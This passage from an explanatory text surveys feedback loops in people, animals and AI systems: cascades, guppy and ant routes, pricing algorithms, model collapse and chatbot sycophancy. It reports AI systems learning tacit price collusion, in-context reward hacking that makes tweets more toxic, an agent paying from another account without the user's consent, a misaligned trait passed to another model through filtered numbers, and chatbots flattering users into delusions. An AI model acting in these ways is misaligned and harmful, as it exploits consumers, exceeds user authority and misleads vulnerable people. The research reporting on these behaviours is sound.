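Someone late in the queue is right 71 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than someone who chose alone, who would be right 67 per cent of the time. But if 101 people each reported their own signal, the majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if people could see their predecessors' signals as well as their choices, a long enough run of contrary signals would change everyone's behaviour.

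Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a little contrary evidence can break it. If a public announcement, no more reliable than one person's signal, contradicts the cascade, the odds that it is right fall from 5:2 to 5:4. The next person with a contrary signal then sees odds of 8:5 against the cascade and leaves it, so choices start to reveal information again. People may also conform because others punish them for standing out, because they enjoy fitting in, or because an action works only if others do the same, as with driving on the right or the conventions that groups of language models form. Unlike a cascade, conformity of these kinds tends to get harder to break the longer it lasts.

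### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Six people took turns to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each person knew the earlier guesses and saw the colour of one ball from the urn, which pointed to the correct urn two times in three. According to *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2004), a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64 per cent of 45 rounds, and formed but broke in another 27 per cent. Hung and Plott replicated the finding in *Information Cascades*.

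People did not follow the theory closely. Anderson and Holt's participants went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own ball contradicted it. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether people in cascades weigh up the evidence as the theory assumes. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than the theory did.

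A cascade has little time to break in a group of only six people. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people, with signals that were right either five or six times in nine. Unbroken cascades appeared in only 17 of 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of 116 sequences of 40, although in theory practically every group should have entered a cascade and stayed in it. In most groups, cascades repeatedly formed and collapsed.

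In 84 per cent of cases, the person who broke a cascade had a signal that contradicted it, so later people had reason to take notice of the break. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was on the right answer more than 21 per cent of the time, whereas a right cascade was followed by a wrong one less than 6 per cent of the time. Groups therefore moved towards the right answer, but slowly, because most of the wrong cascades that broke soon re-formed on the same wrong answer.

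Cascades held up better in one extra session, where private signals were more accurate. The signals were right three times in four, and 28 of 30 sequences of 20 people had an unbroken cascade. This may do little harm, because cascades based on good signals are usually right, but it shows that cascades are not always as fragile as they were in the other sessions.

Participants also departed from the theory when the evidence was evenly balanced, following their own signal 85 per cent of the time instead of tossing a coin. If signals are right two times in three, this lowers the share of groups that would end in a wrong cascade from 29 per cent to 23 per cent. If everyone always followed their own signal in this position, the share would be 20 per cent. People lose nothing by doing so, because both options are equally likely to be right, and they give those who choose later more information.

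### When someone can check

People in a cascade might not have to guess if they can investigate. Lukyanov and Cheredina (2025), in *False Cascades and the Cost of Truth*, added this possibility to the model. Each person in turn can pay a cost c to check a claim. If the claim is true, the check finds public proof with probability p. If it is false, the check never finds anything. Being right is worth 1, and finding proof earns a further reward V. Someone who thinks the claim has a probability x of being true, where x is at most ½, should check if

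x × p × (1 + V) > c

This is because a successful check turns a wrong rejection into a correct acceptance and also earns the reward. The original 2025 version concluded that if this holds at even odds, a newly formed wrong cascade can be overturned, because someone with a contrary signal will want to check.

A 2026 revision reaches the less hopeful conclusion that, as long as checking has a cost, there will certainly be only finitely many checks, and a single failed check can make a false cascade permanent. For example, suppose everyone is rejecting a true claim, with the odds 5 to 2 against it, and let p = 0.9, V = 1 and c = 0.4. A person with a favourable signal puts the odds at 5 to 4 against, so x = 4/9 and the expected gain from checking is 0.8, twice the cost. The check finds proof nine times in ten, which ends the cascade.

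The tenth time, the test finds nothing. Everyone saw the attempt, and the test would probably have found proof if there were any, so the odds against the claim lengthen to 25 to 2. The next person with a favourable signal thinks the claim has only a 14 per cent chance of being true. Their expected gain from checking is 0.25, which is less than the cost, so neither they nor anyone after them will check. Two people in a row declining to check would have the same effect, because declining reveals an unfavourable signal.

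False claims that everyone accepts are a different problem, because in this model no check can prove a claim false. Once people are confident enough, a failed check would not change what they do, so their only reason to check is the hope of a reward. Lukyanov and Cheredina show that easier checks, better tests and larger rewards make people more willing to investigate, but none guarantees that a group will find the truth.

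### Guppies on the long way round

Animals can also pass on poor plans. Laland and Williams (1998), in *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy*, trained small groups of guppies to swim to a feeder by a long route that took a lot of energy, and trained other groups to use a shorter one. They then replaced the trained fish one at a time with untrained fish. The newcomers kept using the long route after all the trained fish were gone. At first, they also did worse than fish that learned alone, so being in the group had made it harder for them to find the better route.

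Guppies swim in shoals, which protects them from predators, and a fish that leaves the shoal to try a short cut takes a risk. The fish may therefore have taken the longer route because it was safer to stay with the shoal, rather than because they had acquired a false belief about the route. Bates and Chappell (2002), in *Inhibition of optimal behavior by social transmission in the guppy*, repeated the experiment with a group trained on the long route, replicated the original finding and concluded that the effect depends on shoaling.

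In Brown and Laland (2002), *Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy*, untrained fish overwhelmingly escaped by the route that their trained companions took. After the researchers removed those companions, the fish were equally likely to use either route, but they still escaped faster than fish that had never had trained companions. They had learned how to escape, but they preferred one route only while the trained fish were present.

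If the same is true of the feeding routes, each guppy could be doing the best it can while the shoal wastes energy every day. Teaching a single fish the short route would then achieve little, because it would still have to choose between taking that route and staying with the shoal.

### Ants and the second bridge

Ants can lock a whole colony into a poor route without any ant comparing the alternatives. As they walk, Argentine ants lay a chemical trail, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. Deneubourg and colleagues (1990), in *The Self-Organizing Exploratory Pattern of the Argentine Ant*, offered a colony two bridges of equal length. Traffic was evenly split at first but soon concentrated on one of them. They described each ant's probability of choosing bridge A with a formula that fits their data well when k is about 20:

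P(A) = (k + A)²/[(k + A)² + (k + B)²]

Here A and B are the numbers of ants that have already taken each bridge. The first ant has no preference. If by chance the first ten ants all take bridge A, the next takes A too with probability 30²/(30² + 20²), or 69 per cent. Each ant that follows strengthens the trail for the next, a process called positive feedback.

This process usually leads ants to the shorter of two bridges, because those that take it get back sooner and their trail builds up first. Goss and colleagues showed this in *Self-organized Shortcuts in the Argentine Ant* (1989), but when they provided only a long bridge and added a much shorter one after 30 minutes, most of the colony stayed on the long one. If 100 ants have crossed the long bridge and none the short one, the formula gives the next ant a 97 per cent chance of taking the long one.

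About three ants in a hundred would still try the short bridge, whereas a greedy learner never tries the better option again. But the trail reflects how many ants have used each bridge more than how good the bridge is, and the three ants on the short bridge lay far less of it than the 97 on the long one. More exploration would help only if it outweighed the traffic on the long bridge, or if the old trail faded faster.

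Some ants follow trails but also act on evidence of their own. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992), in *Trails and U-turns in the Selection of a Path by the Ant Lasius niger*, studied black garden ants, which often turn back when a path leads them too far off course. Colonies of these ants could switch to a shorter bridge that appeared late.

### A market for unknown songs

Download counts work rather like a trail, since they record how many people chose a song, and people use them to decide what to try. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured the effect on a music website. Its 14,341 visitors, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by bands they didn't know.

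Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero in all eight worlds, so any consistent difference between them had to come from the choices of the people in them. Ordinarily, nobody can make this comparison for a hit song, because only one history of its success can be observed.

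When people could see how often each song had been downloaded, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also became harder to predict which songs would succeed. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th out of 48 among visitors who chose independently, but it came first in one of the eight groups that saw the download counts and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, in which the website listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the page.

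Quality still mattered, if we measure it by what people chose independently. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere. A song's popularity in one world is harder to call a mistake than an ant colony's choice of the wrong bridge, because people may enjoy a song more when others like it.

Salganik and Watts later tested the effect of false download counts in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. They reversed the songs' true popularity, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. A false count could lead visitors to try a song, but they could listen to it before deciding whether to download it.

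### When learners share everything

Ants and music listeners mostly see what others chose, not how well those choices turned out. Sharing results should prevent many errors, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that too much sharing can also cause them. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated scientists who choose between a familiar method and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of the new method, uses whichever method looks better, as the greedy learner does, and revises that opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

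Groups in which all the scientists saw one another's results agreed fastest. But they settled on the worse method more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results.

The earlier greedy learner shows how this can happen. It chose between a safe option that succeeded half the time and a new one that succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and it had a 43 per cent chance of permanently abandoning the new one. Suppose ten such learners each try the new option once a round, pool their results and drop it together if failures ever outnumber successes. About 6 per cent of these groups will abandon the better option, after which nobody is left to produce evidence in its favour.

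Ten learners who never communicate do much worse on average, since each still has a 43 per cent chance of giving up on the better option. But the chance that all ten give up is only about 1 in 5,000, so almost every such group contains somebody who keeps using the better option and could persuade the others to return to it if they communicated. A sparse network lets information spread while keeping the whole group from acting on the same bad luck at once. The group takes longer to agree, however, and in the meantime more of its members use the worse option.

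Later work has narrowed Zollman's claim a good deal. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the model's assumptions and found that more communication did harm only when learning was hard, with few scientists, few trials per round and a very small difference between the methods. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja) changed how the simulated scientists judge theories and interact, and found that the effect of connectedness depended heavily on the conditions.

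In an experiment with people, however, Mason and Watts (2012) found that groups did better when their networks spread information quickly (*Collaborative Learning in Networks*). Each group of 16 searched a hidden landscape for high-scoring points, a kind of problem on which researchers had expected sparse networks to do better. The result is a good reason not to cut people off from one another on the basis of a simulation, but it doesn't refute Zollman's model, because the participants searched among many points rather than choosing between two methods.

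### Does smoking spread?

The earlier accounts of addiction concerned what a drug does to one brain, but other people also affect whether someone starts, continues or stops. Bikhchandani and colleagues gave teenage drug use as an example of a choice where cascades might form, because seeing friends take a drug is a strong reason to try it and seeing them refuse is a reason not to. This could explain why drug use is common in one school and rare in another, but not why people continue after their own experience has taught them more than their friends could.

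Christakis and Fowler's *The Collective Dynamics of Smoking in a Large Social Network* (2008) used records from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health study in Massachusetts, to reconstruct the social ties of 12,067 people between 1971 and 2003. Smokers clustered in the network, and the clustering extended to friends of friends of friends. As smoking became less common, whole groups of connected people quit at about the same time, and the remaining smokers moved to the edges of the network.

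Christakis and Fowler then estimated how a person's chance of smoking changed when somebody close to them quit.

| Who quit | Reduction in the person's chance of smoking |
|---|---|
| Spouse | 67% |
| Friend | 36% |
| Co-worker in a small firm | 34% |
| Sibling | 25% |

They found no such effect between immediate neighbours. This counts against the idea that something local, such as a change in cigarette prices, caused everybody to quit together.

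But similar people also befriend and marry each other, which sociologists call *homophily*. Shalizi and Thomas (2011), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, argued that this can produce the same pattern without any influence. Imagine that half of all smokers are health-conscious and have a 60 per cent chance of quitting in the next few years, while the other half have a 10 per cent chance. Smokers befriend only their own type, and nobody influences anybody. A smoker whose friend quits then has a 53 per cent chance of quitting, and a smoker whose friend doesn't quit has a 25 per cent chance. Quitting looks contagious, but the friend's decision is only evidence of which type the smoker is.

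Comparing only people who smoked at the start doesn't solve the problem, since everyone in this example did. Researchers would have to measure health-consciousness and every other trait that affects both friendship and smoking. Researchers had also used the direction of friendships as evidence of influence. If influence is at work, a person named as a friend should affect the person who named them more than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas showed that this asymmetry can also arise without influence, if the people whom others name as friends differ systematically from those who name them.

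Cohen-Cole and Fletcher had already shown how easily this kind of analysis can go wrong. In *Detecting Implausible Social Network Effects in Acne, Height, and Headaches* (2008), they applied a similar method to data on American teenagers and found that acne, height and headaches all appeared to spread between friends. The effects shrank once the researchers allowed for the teenagers' shared surroundings.

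Smoking may still spread between friends. VanderWeele (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Contagion Effects in Social Networks*, calculated how strong a hidden similarity between friends would have to be to explain the results away. He judged the findings on smoking reasonably robust, and more so than similar findings on happiness and loneliness. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on a judgement about how alike friends are in ways that nobody measured.

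Assigning people to each other at random avoids the problem, because they can't have chosen each other for being alike. Eisenberg, Golberstein and Whitlock (2014), in *Peer Effects on Risky Behaviors*, studied students whose colleges had assigned them a roommate. A roommate's binge drinking affected students' own drinking, but there was little evidence of an effect on smoking, and only tentative signs that it might go in opposite directions for men and women. However, results from assigned roommates are weak evidence about spouses, between whom Christakis and Fowler found by far the largest effect.

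## Feedback loops among artificial agents and their users

Friends who influence each other form a loop, since what one person does comes back to them through the other. Whether a small error grows or fades in a loop depends on its *gain*, g, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a deviation. After n trips, a deviation d has become

gⁿ × d

With a gain g of 0.9, about 35 per cent of the deviation is left after ten trips, but with a gain of 1.1 it grows to 2.6 times its original size. If every trip also adds a new error b, the total levels off at b/(1 − g) as long as g is below 1. The overestimates in Q-learning levelled off in this way because the discount of 0.9 acted as the gain.

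### The 23-million-dollar book

In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon formed a feedback loop with a gain above 1. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million.

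Eisen watched the prices and found that once a day the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Prices therefore rose by about 27 per cent each cycle (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). They peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. From there, the same two rules would have returned the price to its peak in about 51 days.

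Each rule makes some sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that the second didn't own the book and needed a margin because it would have to buy the rival's copy to fill an order. Prices would have drifted down if that margin had been below 0.17 per cent, and an upper limit on the price would have stopped the spiral at any margin. Both programs followed fixed rules and learned nothing from failing to sell a book for a million dollars.

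### Programs that learn to charge more

Programs that do learn can also end up charging high prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program saw the prices from the previous round, chose its next price and received its profit as reward. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Pairs of programs typically ended up with profits between 70 and 90 on a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 100 is what a monopoly would earn.

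The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other. The rival cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over the next several rounds. Undercutting was unprofitable overall because a price war followed the quick gain. Unlike the booksellers' prices, which rose until somebody stepped in, these prices settled at a level that each program had learned to maintain by cutting its own price when undercut.

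Some of the high prices set by pricing programs might come from a failure to learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that programs tended to settle on high prices when they updated their estimate only for the price they had just charged. When they also worked out what other prices would have earned, competition pushed prices much lower. A program that learns only from the price it charged can underrate a lower price after a bad early result and rarely try it again.

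Language models can learn to set high prices through memory, without any change to their weights. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave pricing agents built on GPT-4 a record of past rounds and let them write notes for their later selves. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on seemingly harmless details in the wording of their instructions. Both results come from simulated markets, which are much simpler than real ones.

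### Training on a model's own output

Language models form a slower loop through their training data. They write text that people publish online, and developers collect that text to train later models.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the danger with a fair die. Suppose somebody rolls it ten times and then reweights it to match the results. If no 2 came up, the reweighted die can never roll a 2, and neither can any die based on it. The chance that at least one face never comes up in the first ten rolls is 73 per cent.

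The same thing happens to a bell curve. Suppose we draw n numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n numbers from that, and so on. If each fit uses the average squared distance from the sample's own mean as its variance, the expected variance after t generations is

E[σₜ²] = σ₀² × [(n − 1)/n]ᵗ

The variance shrinks because the sample's mean always lies at least as close to the sample as the true mean does. With a sample of 100, the variance falls by 1 per cent per generation on average, leaving about 37 per cent after 100 generations.

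Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But the variance in a typical run still shrinks to about 36 per cent of its original value after 100 generations, because a gain of 10 per cent followed by a loss of 10 per cent leaves less than the starting amount. A few runs in which the variance grows keep the average up. Without the correction, the variance in a typical run falls to about 13 per cent, which fits the finding in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) that biased estimation speeds up the process.

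Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that if a normal distribution is repeatedly fitted to a fixed-size sample from the previous fit, its variance goes to zero in the long run, even when each fit uses the unbiased variance estimate. They call the general process, in which models are trained on data generated by earlier models, *model collapse*. Early on, a model loses information about rare events. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

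Researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of real texts, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. Later models got worse at predicting real text when the researchers kept none of the original text, but the decline was minor when they mixed in a random tenth of it at every generation.

Later models erred by producing more of the text to which the first model would have assigned the highest probability, and also by producing some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages. A model trained on such text learns its mistakes too.

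### What keeping the original data achieves

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that these experiments mostly discard old data after each generation, while in practice data accumulate. They compared the two cases in a simple linear model where each generation adds the same amount of new random error. If each model trains only on the newest output, the errors add up. If every earlier batch stays in the training set, the newest batch at generation i is only 1/i of the data, so its error is scaled by 1/i and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The total squared error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

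| What each new model trains on | Squared error after 100 generations (first model = 1) |
|---|---|
| Only the newest output | 100 |
| Only new output, but more of it each time | 5.2 |
| The original data and all later output | 1.6 |

The second row shows that a larger training set isn't enough, since its error still grows without limit, although slowly.

Experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, had similar results. Errors on the original stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data helps even when people didn't write it. Keeping old data helped less with a program that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and its faces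 lost details such as glasses.

The dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely under realistic conditions but concede that models will lose some rare kinds of data. Schaeffer was also a lead author of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' reply, so this is one side's reading of the evidence.

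Even when its error stays bounded, a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. The mathematical reassurance also has limits. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it also constructs artificial cases without those assumptions in which models collapse arbitrarily fast. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses doubt that results for linear models carry over to modern systems.

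Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, study groups of models that train on one another's output. They focus on where the data come from rather than how much synthetic data a model gets. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, and model B trains partly on A's output and partly on a fixed, reliable source. A collapses, and so does B, because it keeps receiving A's errors. If A also drew on the reliable source, neither would collapse, however long the training went on. The proofs cover linear regression and a broader class of statistical models, so they suggest what might happen with language models but don't guarantee it.

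*It's All Training* (2026) reports encouraging results for carefully made synthetic data. Its models learned entirely from synthetic text based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. One with about 600 million weights came within 4.7 percentage points of Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, after training on far less text. It did much worse on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps. The study covered only one round of generating text and training on it, and nearly every example was based on a source. Its results therefore don't contradict the experiments in which models repeatedly train on their own output without basing it on sources.

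By 2026, few researchers dispute that repeatedly training a model on only its own output damages it. It is less clear how much rare knowledge future models will lose when human and synthetic text accumulate together, and how much harm that loss will do.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Filtering bad content out of synthetic data may not stop one model from passing a preference to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

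The researchers repeated this with a model that had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of ordinary questions, while models trained on numbers from a normal teacher almost never did.

Cloud and colleagues found that when a teacher model that loved owls generated lists of numbers, a student model trained on those lists could come to love owls too, even though a reader would see no sign of owls in them. The trait generally passed only between models that had started from the same or closely matching weights. A model uses the same weights for many purposes, so training that makes the teacher love owls also slightly changes how it continues a list of numbers. A student with the same starting weights can most easily copy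 those changes by shifting its weights in a similar direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, very small training step.

This is learning, because the student model's weights changed and the trait remained afterwards. Merely putting the numbers in a model's prompt did not pass on the trait. The trait passes only between related models, which limits its spread somewhat, but developers commonly train new models on the output of closely related ones.

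### Conventions nobody chose

Models can also influence one another without any training. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) put language-model agents in groups of two dozen or more. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list, earning points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last few encounters. No agent was told that it belonged to a group, yet the whole group usually settled on one name.

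Some names won much more often than others, even when agents with no history showed no preference among them. A loop can produce such a collective bias from a very slight tendency. Suppose agents choose between two names, and in every round each agent adopts the name that most of three randomly chosen agents used. If a share x of a large group uses the first name, the share in the next round is

3x² − 2x³

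An even split stays even, but each round multiplies a small lean towards either name by about 1.5. If 51 per cent of agents start with the first name, 58 per cent use it after five rounds and 92 per cent after ten. The group turns a lean of one percentage point into near-unanimity, although detecting that lean by testing individual agents would take thousands of trials.

Ashery and colleagues also found that a large enough committed minority could overturn an established convention, though the size required varied greatly between models and conventions. A naming convention is harmless, and following it is correct, because any name works if everyone uses it. The agents learned the convention only through their short record of encounters, so clearing that record would have removed it.

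Groups of agents can also abandon a correct answer during debate. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) had copies of a single model debate exam questions. Among the Qwen models, the share of initially correct majorities that ended up wrong ranged from 5.11 to 47.56 per cent. No weights changed during the debates, so these reversals came from interaction alone. Copies of one model tend to share its mistakes, whereas each person in an information cascade starts with their own signal. Agreement between copies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

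### Loops during deployment

An agent working alone can form a feedback loop with its surroundings, because its actions change what it sees next. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, shows how this loop can make an agent's behaviour worse while it gets better at its stated goal. Pan calls this *in-context reward hacking*, meaning that both the agent's score on the measured goal and a harmful side effect have increased by the end of a run.

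In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories in the style of four news organisations. GPT-3.5 judged whether each new tweet was more engaging than the previous one, and GPT-4 started its next attempt from the winner. Over about eleven rounds, the tweets became more engaging by this measure and also more toxic. One began as a sad report of a deadly crowd crush in Seoul and ended by blaming the country's leaders and warning readers that their city could be next.

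Asking for tweets that were "not toxic" reduced the drift but did not end it. Larger models from the Claude 3 family produced more engaging and more toxic tweets than smaller ones. When Pan made four agents compete, with each starting its next tweet from the most engaging one any of them had written, engagement and toxicity rose again. Preventing an agent from seeing its own old tweets would therefore not have stopped the feedback loop.

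The average toxicity score stayed at or below about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the tweets were still fairly mild. The experiment measured engagement only by which tweets GPT-3.5 picked, and human readers might tire of the strident tone.

Another set of experiments used 144 simulated tasks in which agents worked with tools, such as payment apps, that were set up to return errors. In one run, an agent that lacked the money for a payment tried to add funds to the account, failed, and then paid from a different account without asking the user. On average, the agents' violations became more serious as they encountered more errors, perhaps partly because they had run out of permitted methods. Pan also reports that helpfulness rose with each round of errors, but the helpfulness score is a running total that cannot fall, so the increase shows only that agents finished some tasks despite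 errors.

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the better tweets and bolder payments came from text in the agent's context, which would not have carried over to a new task. Pan acknowledges that the simulations are simpler than the real world, and the models are now old. Still, the increase in toxicity became statistically detectable only after several rounds, so a test that ends after one reply can miss such a problem.

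Such a loop could last longer if the agent stored its output and later retrieved it. *RAG Collapse* reports that a language model's responses become less varied when it retrieves documents it wrote itself. Deleting those documents would break the loop, but a model already trained on them would keep what it had learned.

### People who pick up a program's bias

In Pan's experiments only the text changed, but people may learn from the AI systems they use. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) traces a small bias from people to a neural network and on to other people. Participants briefly saw groups of twelve faces and judged whether each group looked more happy or more sad on average. The groups were balanced, so half of the answers should have been "sad". The first participants answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time,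 and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time.

Training a network to be accurate can be enough to amplify a bias in its data. Suppose the faces give it no useful information, but 53 per cent of the answers it learns from are "sad". It will match the most answers by always answering "sad", which increases the bias from 3 percentage points above an even split to 50. The faces gave the real network some useful information, so it amplified the bias by less than this.

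New participants then judged groups of faces, saw the network's answer for each group and could change their own. Over the experiment, the share of "sad" judgements they made before seeing the network's answer rose from about 51 per cent to about 61 per cent, so they had learned a bias and weren't just deferring to the network. People who interacted with other people's answers instead showed no such increase. An accurate program made people more accurate.

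The lean grew from 3 points in the first group of people to 15 in the network and was about 11 in the second group, so one trip round the loop multiplied it by nearly 4. It can't keep growing at that rate for long, because a lean can't exceed 50 points. People outside the laboratory also get corrections from sources other than the program, which would slow the growth.

### Delusions shared with a chatbot

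A conversation with a chatbot can also strengthen a user's mistaken belief. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user returns with more confidence. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that this loop can reinforce delusions in vulnerable people, because chatbots tend to agree with users and adapt to them, and people who are ill or isolated may have nobody else to contradict them.

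A chatbot's agreement can make a user overconfident even if the user doesn't reason badly at each step. Suppose a user gives an odd theory a 5 per cent chance of being true, and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. Each time it agrees, the user doubles the odds. After five such replies, the odds have risen from 1:19 to 32:19, or 63 per cent. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the theory was true, its replies are no evidence, and the right figure is still 5 per cent. Even an honest adviser's five replies would not count as five independent opinions.

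Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller model in which false beliefs could grow even when the user updated perfectly given what they believed about the chatbot. Neither preventing the chatbot from stating falsehoods nor warning users that it might be sycophantic fully solved the problem. A chatbot limited to true statements could still select only the facts that supported the user's view. The model shows that a spiral can happen without any prior irrationality, but it can't show how often one does.

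Evidence from real conversations is growing but hard to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and found delusional messages from users and frequent flattery from the chatbots. Researchers can use logs like these to study how a belief develops, but not to estimate how common such harm is, because they selected people who had reported it.

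OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is a large number of people, because the service has hundreds of millions of users. But some of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT, and people who are becoming ill may also use chatbots more often.

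In these conversations, the user does most of the learning, because the chatbot's weights stay fixed. Earlier training on user approval may have made the chatbot agreeable, and if it keeps notes on the user, those notes can carry a delusion into the next conversation. Starting a new chat without the notes resets the chatbot, but the user still holds the belief.

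## Preventing errors and undoing them

Exploration can correct a self-confirming belief, and often takes no more than a second meal at an underrated restaurant. Some trials do far more harm because the agent cannot undo them.

### Exploration without a way back

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved that an agent that explores enough to guarantee optimal behaviour in the long run will eventually meet with disaster if disaster remains possible.

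The guarantee requires the agent to end up acting optimally in every world that a computer could simulate, without knowing in advance which one it is in. Suppose the agent has tried a dangerous manoeuvre several times, always with bad results, and decides never to try it again. One possible world matches everything it has seen so far, but in that world the next attempt would earn the highest possible reward forever. The agent would do badly there, so the guarantee would fail. It therefore has to keep trying the manoeuvre and, by the same argument, every other course of action in every situation that keeps recurring.

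If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and less than 1 per cent after 500. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to do anything else.

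The proof assumes that the true world offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever. It shows that even a forgiving standard of optimality leads to disaster. The standard judges the agent only from its current position, so an agent stuck in a pit counts as optimal if it does as well as it can there.

The result means that in a dangerous world no design can combine safety with a guarantee of finding the best behaviour. It does not mean that all exploration is fatal. An agent that weighs what it might learn from each trial against what it might lose, like the shop with two possible prices, may stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it, even though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

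Their alternative is Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more often it hands over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In a simple simulated world, it outperformed both a weak mentor and earlier agents that had the full guarantee.

But Mentee isn't guaranteed to do better than its mentor, so it may never discover a good option the mentor avoids. Its designers also need a mentor they can trust not to cause a disaster. The theory describes an idealised agent that considers every computable world, which a real machine could only approximate.

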